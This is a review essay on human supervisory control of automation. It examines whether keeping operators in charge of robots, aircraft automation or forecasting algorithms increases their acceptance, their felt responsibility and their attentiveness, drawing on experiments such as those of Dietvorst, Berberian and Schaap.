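# Automation acceptance and the sense of responsibility: does staying in charge of automation make operators more attentive?

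## What does it mean to remain in charge of automation?

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have asked for decades how much control a person should keep over a machine that can do most of a job alone, and how keeping that control affects the person. People often expect operators who stay in charge of their automation to use it more willingly, feel responsible for the outcome, and therefore watch more closely. This expectation combines several claims, and some could be true without the others.

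The job resembles one that Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007) sketched for the US Army in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*. One operator works with two ground robots and an uncrewed surveillance helicopter. The team has to make a stretch of town safe for an approaching convoy by finding a car with a mine in it, neutralising the mine and dealing with any enemy nearby. The operator has three monitors, with video from the vehicles on the left, the screen for giving orders in the middle and a tactical map on the right. For much of the mission the vehicles steer, search and aim on their own. The operator judges how well they are doing and takes over when poor steering or aim would delay or wreck the mission. An obstacle in the road, a lost radio link or a mechanical failure forces a new plan. The paper proposes a design and reports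 no results.

Suppose now that this operator decides how much each vehicle does by itself. She can hand over the whole search in one command, or plan the route in detail and follow each machine along it. The expectation about her then has three links:

- Control raises acceptance. She will be more willing to use the automation, which could show in her stated attitude or in how often she actually switches it on.
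- Control raises felt responsibility. She will have a stronger sense of her own that the outcome is primarily hers to secure.
- Felt responsibility raises attention. Because the outcome feels like hers, she will keep a closer watch on the vehicles and on what is going on around them.

Staying in charge of automation could easily make an operator accept it more without making her more attentive. She might like the software because she chose its settings, and check it less for the same reason.

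### Who sets the level of automation

In what researchers call supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes, instead of doing the task by hand. The level of automation is how much of the task the machine does and how much authority it has to decide and act. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published an influential ten-step scale, running from fully manual work to a machine that acts without asking anyone. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, points out that the scale covers the relation between person and machine but largely leaves open what the machine is doing. The psychologist Raja Parasuraman, with Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, had already filled part of that gap in 2000 by splitting a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information,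 analysing it, deciding and acting. The US Army's THAAD missile defence system, for instance, heavily automates the first three stages and leaves a human to execute the action.

Miller's own account has more to do with being in charge. He counts a system as more automated if the operator can give it broader tasks, if it needs less approval, or if it controls more resources. In his example, a travel assistant who can act on an order to get the boss to Los Angeles by Monday has more autonomy than one who must be told which booking site to use. An assistant also has more autonomy if they can hand over finished tickets without asking at each step, or if they may spend $5,000 when a colleague needs approval above $100.

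Designers can fix the level of automation in advance (static automation) or let it vary during work. In adaptive automation, the system changes the level. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes this as a real-time change in the degree of automation, with triggers such as poor task performance or high workload. In adaptable automation, the operator chooses and changes the level.

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment in which participants supervised an unmanned aircraft and an unmanned ground vehicle in a simulated reconnaissance mission. In the static condition, target-recognition software came on however well the participant was doing. In the adaptive condition, it came on only for participants who had noticed fewer than half of the changes on a map of the area. An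 adaptable version would have let participants switch the software on or off themselves. Choosing the level of automation is extra work for the operator, but a system that resets itself is harder to predict.

The literature does not use "adaptive" and "adaptable" consistently. Freedy and colleagues call their interface "adaptive" although they want the user to be in charge of the adaptation, and Miller, in his title, uses the same word for an architecture in which a supervisor assigns tasks. By the definitions above, both designs are at least partly adaptable.

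Whoever sets the level of automation, the operator can still control individual actions. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after the operator approves, while under management by exception it acts unless the operator stops it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that early adaptive systems should leave decision authority with the operator, either with a message that requests permission to switch the automation on or with one that says it will come on unless the operator overrides it. Both methods leave the final decision to the operator, but if the operator is looking elsewhere, the machine does nothing under consent and acts under exception.

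### Four things that "responsible" can mean

Hardly anyone in this literature disputes that a human should stay in charge, but there is much less agreement on what that involves. Reising and Taylor, introducing the work of a NATO task group on unmanned military vehicles, assume that operators "will always be in the loop in some fashion". According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, a later NATO research group found broad agreement that humans need meaningful control over such systems, but differing views on what meaningful control means in practice.

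Much of the confusion arises because "responsible" can mean four different things. Suppose the software in the convoy mission passes the mined car as harmless, and the convoy drives into it. The operator had an assigned duty, because her commander put her in charge of the route. She also had a causal share in the result, which is the part her own choices played, and it may have been tiny if she couldn't check the sensor in time. Her felt responsibility was her own sense, before and during the mission, that the outcome was primarily hers to secure. Afterwards she may also face liability, if a court or a disciplinary board makes her answer for the loss. She could have any one of these with very little of the others.

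Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo write that "ultimate responsibility for system outcomes always resides with the human". This describes a duty, but the human may not feel responsible or have much influence over the outcome. Several writers worry about the gap between duty and influence. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) warns designers against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially when society still holds those people responsible for what the system does. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024) asks for consistency between capability, authority, control and responsibility. Both recommendations concern design, whereas the claim tested here is psychological and depends on whether operators feel responsible.

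Felt responsibility is easily confused with accountability and the sense of agency. Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's performance to someone else. An employer can impose it, and it may or may not make an operator feel responsible. The sense of agency is the experience of causing an event through one's own action. A night nurse can feel responsible for a sleeping patient without feeling that she is causing anything. An operator who clicks "approve" two hundred times a shift may feel each click as her own act and still regard the software as responsible for the result. Experiments that measure agency or accountability therefore provide only indirect evidence about felt responsibility.

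### Attention to what?

"More attentive" can also mean several things. An operator can attend to her own task, to the automation's performance, or to the wider situation. The simulated reconnaissance mission involved all three. For their own tasks, participants identified targets that the aircraft had found, rerouted the ground vehicle when something blocked its path, and listened for messages with their call sign. When the recognition software took over identifying targets, its answers also needed checking. Icon changes on the situation map and questions about where the enemy was and how threatening it was tested situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

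The different things an operator can feel responsible for compete for her attention. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency, which here means checking automation less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant, occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. So a complacent operator may be working hard. An operator who feels responsible for the mission might put more effort into the part she does by hand and pay less attention to the automation as a result.

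Automation bias is a different failure, in which people follow a machine's advice, or miss what it fails to flag, without checking other information. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and choose a friendly unit to engage it. Some got only relevant facts, such as distances, for each possible pairing. Others got recommendations, in the form of a ranked list, a top three or a single best choice. The software was right either 80 or 60 percent of the time. Good recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate. When the recommendations were wrong, accuracy fell drastically, as much with the ranked list as with the single best choice, while participants given only the facts showed no such drop. The drop was larger with the more reliable software, presumably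 because its errors were rare enough that people stopped looking for them. All of these participants made the choice themselves, but having that authority did not make them check the recommendations. The experiment varied the aid and its reliability, so it cannot show how much worse they would have done with less authority.

### Where the expectation came from

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers automate because they regard operators as unreliable, then leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are mostly monitoring and taking over in an emergency, and automation makes operators worse at both. Manual skills decay without use, yet an emergency requires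 more skill than usual. Operators also lose their sense of what the process is doing. In manual plants, they would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, whereas someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has to act on very little information.

Bainbridge's argument about monitoring is the most relevant to whether felt responsibility improves attention. Citing Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance experiments, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators write a log does not help much, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the computer is there because it decides better and faster than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".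 Felt responsibility is a kind of motivation, so if motivation cannot extend attention past half an hour, felt responsibility alone should not either. But this limit applies to displays where almost nothing happens. An operator with three vehicles and a stream of messages has a different problem, closer to the competition between tasks described above.

Bainbridge also described the resulting job as "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to acquire or maintain the qualities that the responsibility requires. Attention fails in such a job even though the responsibility is great. On acceptance, she reported an anecdote from a single automated plant, where the night shift switched the process back to manual unless management was present. She took this as a sign of how much people value skill, including knowing that they could take over if necessary. She also cited a preliminary study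 by Ekkers and colleagues, in which operators of highly controllable processes reported less stress and a greater feeling of achievement. Good automatic control counted towards controllability as well as manual control did, so the benefit may have come from having a process that responds properly rather than from controlling it manually.

The problems Bainbridge described forty years ago remain. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* cites Strauch's later assessment that aviation has become safer as people learned to manage these ironies without solving them, and that more autonomous systems have brought new ones. One example is Mica Endsley's "autonomy conundrum," in which operators lose situation awareness as automation takes on more, and so become less likely to step in when needed.

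Charles Billings, at NASA's Ames Research Center, turned similar concerns into principles for aircraft, which he called human-centred automation. He set them out in a 1991 technical memorandum and then in the book *Aviation Automation* (1997). Under these principles, the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight and so must be in command. To command, the pilot must be involved, and to be involved, the pilot must be informed. The automation must be predictable, and the pilot must be able to monitor it. The automation should also monitor the pilot. The pilot should know what the automation is set to do, and the automation should have information about what the pilot intends. Billings also placed management by consent and management by exception on a range from hand-flying to full autonomy.

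Billings argues that pilots must have command of the flight because they will answer for it. This report examines the reverse expectation, that having control makes operators feel responsible. Billings could be right about who ought to be in command even if command doesn't change how pilots feel or where they look.

Delegation research in the 2000s explicitly linked control to acceptance. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, listed increased user acceptance among the benefits that adaptable automation can provide, along with better situation awareness, more balanced workload and better performance. The same year, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo explained that many operators, especially those who value their skill at manual control, may be unwilling to let a computer dictate when they get automation and what kind. They cited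 no data for this expectation, but it is a sensible guess about people with a craft and fits Bainbridge's night shift.

### Delegation, step by step

Delegation means giving a machine a task with stated goals and limits while keeping authority over it and responsibility for the result. Christopher Miller, of the research firm Smart Information Flow Technologies, took the model from human organisations, where managers answer for delegated work without dictating every step. His first requirement in *Delegation Architectures* is that the supervisor keep overall responsibility for the outcome and enough authority to match. The supervisor must also know the subordinate's abilities and limits, and be able to give orders in as much or as little detail as she likes, in a language both sides share. The subordinate must be competent and have some freedom to decide, because otherwise the supervisor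 saves no effort.

Miller's software for this is called Playbook, after the book of set moves that a sports team learns. The coach calls a play by name, and the players fill in the details within its limits. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments that used a simple form of Playbook. One person supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag by calling plays, steering the robots from point to point, or both.

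Miller's standard example in the 2005 paper is a play called "Overfly target", in which an aircraft with a suitable sensor gets close enough to a chosen target to take pictures. The play breaks down into getting airborne, flying to the target, photographing it and a closing phase, and the flight breaks down further into a series of waypoints. *Delegation Architectures* distinguishes five ways of instructing a subordinate that fit this task well. The instructions in the table are illustrations, while the required responses follow Miller.

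| Method | A possible instruction | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Have a clear picture of the bridge by noon. | Achieve it by any available means, or report that this is impossible. |
| Plan | Take off, fly up the river, photograph the bridge, come back. | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that this is impossible. |
| Constraint | Do not fly over the town. | Avoid it if possible, and report if not. |
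| Stipulation | Use the second aircraft and pass over the ford. | Do so if possible, and report if not. |
| Policy | A sharp picture matters more than a quick one, and losing the aircraft is worse than having no picture. | Choose whatever scores best by these values. |

An operator can combine different kinds of instruction, and the combination affects how much of the outcome she causes. If she gives only the goal, the software picks the route, and a bad route is largely the software's contribution. If she gives the full plan, the software only has to follow it, even if the river on the route turns out to be covered in fog. Her duty is the same in both cases, but she causes more of the outcome when she gives the full plan. Miller's prototypes did not support all of this when he wrote. Playbook handled plans and stipulations, and a separate system for allocating radio bandwidth on a battlefield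 handled policy. Still, giving instructions could take little effort. In extreme cases, five selections in the mission-planning prototype were enough to produce a workable plan for several aircraft to attack an airfield.

The 2005 paper adds authority as a separate choice. Miller lists seven grades, from "Full", where the machine need not report, down to "None". "Approval" and "Override" correspond to management by consent and management by exception. The grades can differ within one task, so the operator might require approval before an aircraft takes off, leave the flight entirely to the software, and accept only recommendations about the photographs. They can also differ by resource, so the software may use the company's own drone freely but need permission to take the battalion's. Standing rules can limit the software's authority, as when only a human may approve the release of a weapon.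 In some systems the operator cannot inspect individual flight-control commands, so she has to leave those to the machine. Under "Override", the right to intervene may have no practical use, since Miller concedes that nothing guarantees that the human will step in quickly enough or that stepping in will not make the system unstable.

Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, argues that delegating helps a supervisor know what to look for. Because she has said what she wants, she can compare events with that standard, and the information she receives can focus on departures from it. His example is an anaesthetist in charge of several colleagues, who reviews their plans at the start, hears periodic updates, and lets only significant deviations interrupt other work. Miller presents no data of his own to support the argument. The benefit he describes also doesn't depend on a feeling of responsibility,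 because the supervisor knows where to look from having written the instructions. If experiments do find that operators with more control monitor better, they would have to rule out this explanation before attributing the result to responsibility.

The same paper contains a hint that delegation could weaken the feeling. Miller describes delegation as a contract: "perform within the space I have delegated to you and I won't blame you." An operator who thinks of it that way has a reason to attribute some failures to the terms she set and others to the machine, and perhaps to relax about the second kind. Miller also admits that no instruction is complete. Human subordinates fill the gaps with common sense, but machines largely cannot, so the combination of what the supervisor said and what she left unsaid will sometimes produce surprises. An operator who looks only for departures from her instructions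 would miss some of these. For example, the drone may follow its orders exactly and photograph the right bridge from the right height, but do so an hour after the convoy has taken another road.

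## Does control make operators more willing to use automation?

In experiments and surveys, people tend to choose automation more readily when they keep some control over it. But very little control can be enough, and people will often give it up for much better results. Whether control increases acceptance also depends on what counts as acceptance.

Researchers usually measure acceptance by asking people to rate a system, offering a choice between systems, or recording whether people use a system in practice. Bainbridge's anecdote, in which the night shift switched its plant back to manual when management was away, is evidence about actual use. These measures can disagree. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) cites work by Himmelstein and Budescu in which people's stated preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict whether or how they used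 the advice. Actual use is also an imperfect measure, because pilots and plant operators often have little choice about their equipment and may dislike a system they use every day.

The best-known theory of acceptance is the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989 to explain why people adopt or ignore information technology. In his model, people intend to use a system if they believe it will be useful and easy to use. Ghazizadeh, Lee and Boyle extended the model to automation in 2012 by adding trust, the fit between the technology and the task, and feedback from experience. In their version, using automation can change how much a person trusts it and whether they want to use it again.

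Control could affect acceptance through any of these factors. An operator who can correct a route planner's mistakes may find it more useful or trust it with more of the job. She may also find it harder to use, because correcting it takes effort. Schaap and colleagues argue that the older models predate systems that make decisions for people, so they leave out the user's control over those decisions. They want future models to include control as a separate factor. Doing so would make most sense if people value control for its own sake, as well as for the errors it lets them fix.

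### Adjusting a forecast

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who knew nothing about an algorithm's record mostly chose to rely on it. After watching it make mistakes, people were much more likely to choose human forecasts, even if they had seen the algorithm do better. The researchers called this algorithm aversion, and it was the starting point for their 2016 paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Many professionals also do without algorithms. In one survey the paper cites, only 31 percent of 183 clinical psychologists used them to make clinical predictions.

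In their first experiment on control, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated how 20 real high-school students ranked on a standardised maths test. They had nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could also use a statistical model, which the researchers said was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unaltered ones, and only 32 percent chose the model. Others could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 76 percent chose it. When participants could completely overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73 percent chose it.

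The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could not adjust them at all, 47 percent chose the model. This rose to 71 percent when they could adjust them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68 percent when the limit was 2.

The two-point limit is the most informative. A two-point change does very little to correct a forecast that is typically off by more than 17 points, so people probably didn't want the adjustment mainly to fix errors. Those who chose the model moved its forecasts by an average of only 5 points when they could move them by up to 10, and by 1.3 when they could move them by up to 2. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people want some control over the outcome but do not particularly want more. They acknowledge that limits below 2 points or above 10 might have given a different result.

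However, the groups did not face quite the same choice. Someone who takes an adjustable model can still use some of her own judgement, which is a smaller commitment than taking the model alone. The effect also appeared with human advice. In a supplementary study, the researchers offered some people the algorithm's forecasts and others the forecasts of an earlier participant. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to five points raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46 to 69 percent, and the share choosing the earlier participant from 21 to 41 percent. So control seems to make imperfect advice easier to accept, whatever its source.

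The researchers did not test professional forecasters, and they say that doing so would be especially informative. Forecasting a student's exam result is also very different from supervising vehicles or a chemical plant, where conditions can change while the operator is looking at something else.

### What pilots and computer users prefer

In *Automation management strategies*, Olson and Sarter (2000) asked 206 airline pilots to compare management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, and the reason they cited most was control. This fits the expectation that people who value their skill will not want a computer to decide when to act.

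The pilots' preferences shifted towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was less critical. Giving consent takes time and attention, so it makes sense that pilots would want to do less of it when they are busy. But that is also when an operator is least able to watch what the automation does without her consent.

Pilots may also want control because the automation is hard to predict. In the same survey, 78.2 percent said that automation had surprised them, and many found it too easy to override, too difficult, or both. If they prefer to give consent mainly to guard against surprises, a more predictable system might reduce their wish for control. We can't tell from the survey, because it recorded only preferences and experiences. It also didn't test whether pilots properly check what they consent to, which Olson and Sarter later did in an experiment.

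*A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2004) compares adaptable and adaptive automation more directly, although a computer menu is a very simple kind of automation. Findlater and McGrenere asked 27 undergraduates to select a long series of menu items as quickly as possible. Each menu had a section at the top for four items. In the static version, the researchers filled this section with the items the task would use most. In the adaptive version, the software kept changing it to show frequent and recent choices. In the adaptable version, the section began empty, and the students could fill it themselves during a break.

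Fifteen students liked the adaptable menu best, eight the adaptive one and four the static one. The adaptable menu's lead was statistically significant over the static menu but not over the adaptive one. McGrenere and colleagues had earlier found a wider gap in a field study of a word processor, where 65 percent preferred the version they set up themselves and 15 percent the one that changed by itself. The two studies suggest that more people want to make the changes themselves than want the software to make them, but that a sizeable minority is happy to let the software do it.

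The students misjudged what their control achieved. Sixteen of them thought the adaptable menu was the most efficient, but it was never measurably faster than the static one. Students who used it before the other two were slower with it than with the static menu. Three students did not set it up at all, and two filled in only one of the three menus. Four of these five had started with the adaptable menu, so they had not yet seen a well-filled one.

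Setting up the menu also took 142 seconds on average, which the speed measurements left out. After adjustment for improvement from practice alone, the average times suggest that the set-up saved roughly 70 seconds over the next 200 selections, so users would have needed about 400 selections to recover the set-up time. The office assistant whose records supplied the task would have taken about two months to make that many selections from those menus. Many people never make such an effort. Findlater and McGrenere cite research by Mackay on Unix users, who customised very little because of the time, the difficulty and a lack of interest.

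### When something else matters more

Operators may also accept automation because it does things their way. Westin, Borst and Hilburn call this strategic conformance, meaning a match between the machine's way of solving a problem and the individual operator's. In their simulator research, air traffic controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft and later received advice on similar traffic. Some advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution in disguise, and some presented a colleague's different solution. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often.

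The controllers could accept or reject the advice in both cases, so a difference in control cannot explain the result. This complicates the case for control, because an operator who chooses the settings usually also gets automation that works the way she does. She may accept it because of that fit, even if she doesn't especially want to be in charge. Le Goff and colleagues also link acceptability to the sense of agency, which can change without any change in authority. A close fit could be a disadvantage for attention, because software that solves problems as the operator would may also make the mistakes she is least likely to notice.

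People also accept plenty of automation that gives them little control. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They note that services such as Netflix, Kayak and the investment adviser Betterment are widely used, which seems at odds with a general distrust of algorithms.

Schaap and colleagues tested how people weigh control against results. In each of their three experiments, participants read about a human expert and an algorithm side by side, then rated their preference between them on a seven-point scale. Each option either made the decision automatically or gave a recommendation and left the final say to the participant. These two arrangements are close to full automation and management by consent. Each option was also described as producing either good or poor results. The samples add up to 631 people,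 although the paper's abstract gives a total of 841.

The table shows how far the average rating moved towards the algorithm when participants had the final say, and when the algorithm was expected to produce the better result.

| Experiment | Better result | Shift from having the final say | Shift from the better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 21% return instead of 3% | 0.5 points | 2.4 points |
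| Investment of a real £1 | 21% return instead of 3% | No significant effect | 2.0 points |
| Imagined dating service | 95% accuracy instead of 75% | 1.7 points | 1.3 points |

In the investment experiments, results mattered far more than control, which made no significant difference when participants had a real pound to invest. In the dating experiment, control mattered more than accuracy. As with the adjustable forecasts, the wish for control was not specific to machines, since people wanted the final say over a human matchmaker about as much as over a software one.

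Schaap and colleagues conclude that people trade off control against benefits, and that the balance depends on the situation. They found little sign of a general aversion to algorithms. Ratings showed no significant preference for either option in the investment experiments and a slight preference for the human in the dating one. They also cite recent work that questions whether people are averse to algorithms by default, including a 2025 meta-analysis by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela.

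The large difference between the returns, 21 percent against 3 percent, may have influenced the comparison, because it gave people little reason to care who made the final decision. They might have put more weight on control if the choice had been between 9 and 11 percent. The real money was also a small gift from the researchers, so participants who gave up control risked very little. The second experiment therefore does not show that people would give up control when they had something serious to lose.

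Operators may resemble the daters more than the investors. Schaap and colleagues chose dating because a good result is harder to define and a decision may affect a person's identity. Automation might also affect the identity of a pilot who takes pride in flying well. That would help explain why the airline pilots cared so much about consent while the investors cared so little about having the final say. But the two studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

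### Does acceptance lead to less checking?

An operator who accepts automation more readily may also rely on it more and check it less. In that case, any increase in acceptance from staying in charge would work against the expected increase in attentiveness.

The third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues suggests how this could begin. In a first round, 818 people each made ten forecasts. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. Those who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process. After learning how accurate they had been, all participants chose a method for ten more forecasts. Of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts, 30 percent now chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who had not.

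Having had some control apparently made people more willing to give it up. They also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. However, the group without control made no forecasts of its own in the first round, so its members had no feedback on their own performance and may have overestimated how well they would do. This may explain part of the difference.

Handing over completely was a reasonable choice in this experiment, because in the first round the unchanged model was significantly more accurate than people who could adjust it freely. But when an operator has to catch a machine's occasional failures, the same willingness to hand over could leave nobody looking for them. The experiment did not measure whether participants checked the forecasts, and they got no feedback during a round that could have revealed a wrong one.

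In the second round, participants offered adjustments of up to 10 percentiles made more accurate forecasts and earned more than those offered unlimited adjustments. In the first round, people with limited control had been about as satisfied as people with unlimited control. Dietvorst and colleagues note that larger adjustments can help when the forecaster has important information that the algorithm lacks. Operators often have such information. For example, they may have heard on the radio that the convoy has changed its route.

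Giving operators a small amount of control seems like a good choice for a designer who only wants them to use a system. It makes them more willing to use it and limits the damage they can do. But it also leaves them with very little to do, so there is no obvious reason it would make them watch more closely.

In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2001) reviewed research on transport aircraft and reported that once pilots have delegated tasks to automation, they often monitor it too poorly to detect problems. In highly automated cockpits, pilots have moved from a general scan of the instruments to checking particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. The review does not compare pilots who like automation with pilots who dislike it, so it cannot show that acceptance causes the weaker monitoring.

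A pilot can be in control and still miss something important. When a pilot enters a different landing runway, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions already in the flight plan, because they may no longer apply. According to Olson, pilots often fail to notice. They made the runway change themselves, but they did not expect the deletion, so they did not check for it.

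## Does control make operators feel responsible for the outcome?

As automation takes over more of a task, people usually feel less that they are causing what happens. Several experiments support this, but most measure this sense of agency, and fewer studies ask people directly how responsible they feel. In one that did, a 2026 master's thesis, participants felt more responsible for a robot vehicle when it asked them to make decisions.

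These feelings do not depend only on how much control a person has. A computer can make people feel more in control by ignoring some of their commands, and an operator with the final say may have almost no influence on the result.

### Measuring the sense of agency

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people, after a task, to rate how strongly they felt that they caused or controlled an event. But people may infer the answer from what they did instead of recalling what they felt. Someone who pressed no buttons, for example, knows that she caused nothing, whatever she felt at the time.

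Psychologists also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. People judge the same delay between a movement and its result to be shorter when the movement is voluntary than when it is involuntary. Someone who chooses to press a key and then hears a tone will usually think the tone came sooner than if a machine had pushed her finger down. Because she only estimates a length of time, she has little opportunity to give the answer she thinks she should.

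Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used both measures in a flight simulator study, *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, watched an aircraft follow a set route. The aircraft had to change heading when another appeared in its path. The software always detected the conflict, but the researchers varied who dealt with it.

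In the least automated version, the participant chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. In the second version, the computer chose the heading and the participant did the rest. In the third, the computer also set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button. In the fully automatic version, the participant just watched. A message appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command and showed whether the command had resolved the conflict. Participants estimated this delay in each of nine trials per version. After each version, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

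With each step in automation, the delay seemed longer and participants felt less strongly that they had caused the manoeuvre. They pressed the same button in the first three versions, so the differences between those versions must come from what happened before they pressed it. Berberian and colleagues suggest that choosing and planning an action contribute to the sense of agency, as does carrying it out. If so, operators who approve a machine's plan will feel less that they caused the result than if they had made the plan themselves.

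The fully automatic version is harder to interpret because participants pressed no button and instead timed the delay from a light and a sound. This change may explain some of the difference.

Automation affected the estimates for the two longer delays but had no significant effect at 0.75 seconds. This is odd, because earlier studies had found weaker binding at longer delays. The researchers suggest that binding occurs within a range of delays that depends on the task. They compare it to how rats learn to avoid a food that makes them ill, which they do best when the illness follows after a natural delay rather than immediately. The idea is plausible, but one experiment with three delays is not enough to establish it.

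### What does binding measure?

Researchers disagree about whether intentional binding measures agency. Two events might seem closer together in time when people believe that one caused the other, whoever acted. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a review, interprets the simulator results to mean that automation weakened both people's perception of the causal link between an action and its effect and their sense that they were the ones acting.

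If binding reflects perceived causation, a longer estimate of the delay may only show that an operator supervising automation finds it less obvious how a command leads to a result. She might still feel fully in charge. To separate the explanations, a study could have participants also estimate the delay after a colleague's button press. If that delay seemed just as short as the delay after their own, binding would have little to do with their own agency. Berberian and colleagues did not make this comparison. Their participants were also busier in the less automated versions, which could have affected their judgement of time.

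The researchers' main evidence that binding tracks agency is that the time estimates and the ratings changed together. The correlation within each participant averaged −0.84, so longer estimates went with weaker feelings of having caused the manoeuvre. But each correlation used only four points, one for each version, and any two measures that change steadily with automation would correlate strongly. The result shows that both change with automation, but not that they measure the same feeling.

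Neither measure recorded whether participants felt responsible for keeping the aircraft safe. Someone who only watched could have felt strongly responsible or not responsible at all. The experiment also did not test whether people with a stronger sense of agency performed better, but the researchers planned to study that next.

### Feeling in control without having more control

Automation can weaken or strengthen the sense of agency, according to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022), a review of research on agency and technology. In one experiment it describes, people moved a dot with help from a computer that ignored only their incorrect commands. When a delay in the dot's response made the game very difficult, people felt more agency with this help than when the computer obeyed every command. Some of their commands did nothing, but the dot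 presumably moved more as they wanted.

The review helps to explain this. Part of the feeling arises before an action, while a person is choosing what to do, and it may be stronger when the choice comes easily. Another part arises afterwards, if the result matches what the person expected. Automation took away the choice in the flight simulator, but in the dot game it probably brought the result closer to what people intended. This may also be why good automatic control added to operators' feeling of controllability in the preliminary plant study that Bainbridge cited.

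If expectations matter, telling operators what a machine is about to do should strengthen their sense of control. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues tested this idea in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (2018), which describes two experiments with an aircraft supervision task. The system gave participants messages about its next action. The researchers reported that these messages improved both acceptance and performance, and concluded that such messages could help supervisors keep a strong sense of control.

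The messages gave participants information but no more authority. So some of the benefits that designers expect from control may come from making the machine predictable. This fits the airline pilots' reports of being surprised by their automation. Performance may have improved simply because participants who knew what the machine would do next had more time to prepare for it.

Pagliari and colleagues propose that explanations increase acceptance by increasing the sense of agency. To show this, researchers would have to rule out that people just prefer systems they understand. If the proposal is right, control might increase both acceptance and felt responsibility by increasing the sense of agency, without either one causing the other.

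The review also describes an experiment that varied how many actions people could choose from. They felt the most agency when they had the most options and the least when they had only one. This could be a problem for management by consent, because an operator who has no time to think of another plan may have no practical option but to accept the machine's plan.

In another experiment in the review, one closer to delegation, people who acted under coercive orders felt less agency than when they chose freely, and people who gave such orders felt less agency than when they acted themselves. A commander and a subordinate could therefore both feel that an action was not quite their own. An operator who delegates a task to a machine might feel the same way.

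Pagliari and colleagues go too far in concluding that ordering someone to do something "inevitably reduces the sense of responsibility". An officer who orders a shot may not feel that she fired it, but still feel responsible for it. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* makes the more cautious claim that agency is linked to feelings of responsibility and regret. The experiment also compared giving an order with acting in person, whereas operators of automation more often choose between giving an instruction and letting the machine follow its defaults. Giving the instruction might well make them feel more involved.

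The sense of agency may also affect attention directly. Pagliari and colleagues cite research in which people monitored events well when they controlled them but paid little attention when they did not. In other studies they cite, brain activity linked to monitoring the results of an action was weaker when people had less sense of agency. Control could therefore improve attention even if operators felt no more responsible. But a weaker brain response to an error in a laboratory does not show that an operator would miss a failing sensor at work.

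The review suggests that even an illusion of control could keep operators engaged, although deliberately creating one raises ethical questions. The illusion also poses a practical problem, because an operator who wrongly believes she is steering may not notice when she needs to take over.

### Asking about responsibility directly

Andersson and Othman (2026) asked people about perceived responsibility itself in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. In their task, which is similar to the convoy mission, an uncrewed ground vehicle transports supplies while a drone flies ahead and sends back its view of the route. The vehicle may meet an obstacle that requires the operator to take control.

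The 33 participants watched videos of simulated missions and made decisions with a keyboard. In the assisted version, the vehicle sent take-over requests, and participants decided whether to intervene. In the autonomous version, the vehicle operated without their input. The drone's information either agreed or conflicted with the vehicle's own sensors.

Participants felt significantly more responsible in the assisted version, without a corresponding increase in mental workload. This is encouraging for designers, who might expect extra decisions to be a burden. But with only 33 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase in workload.

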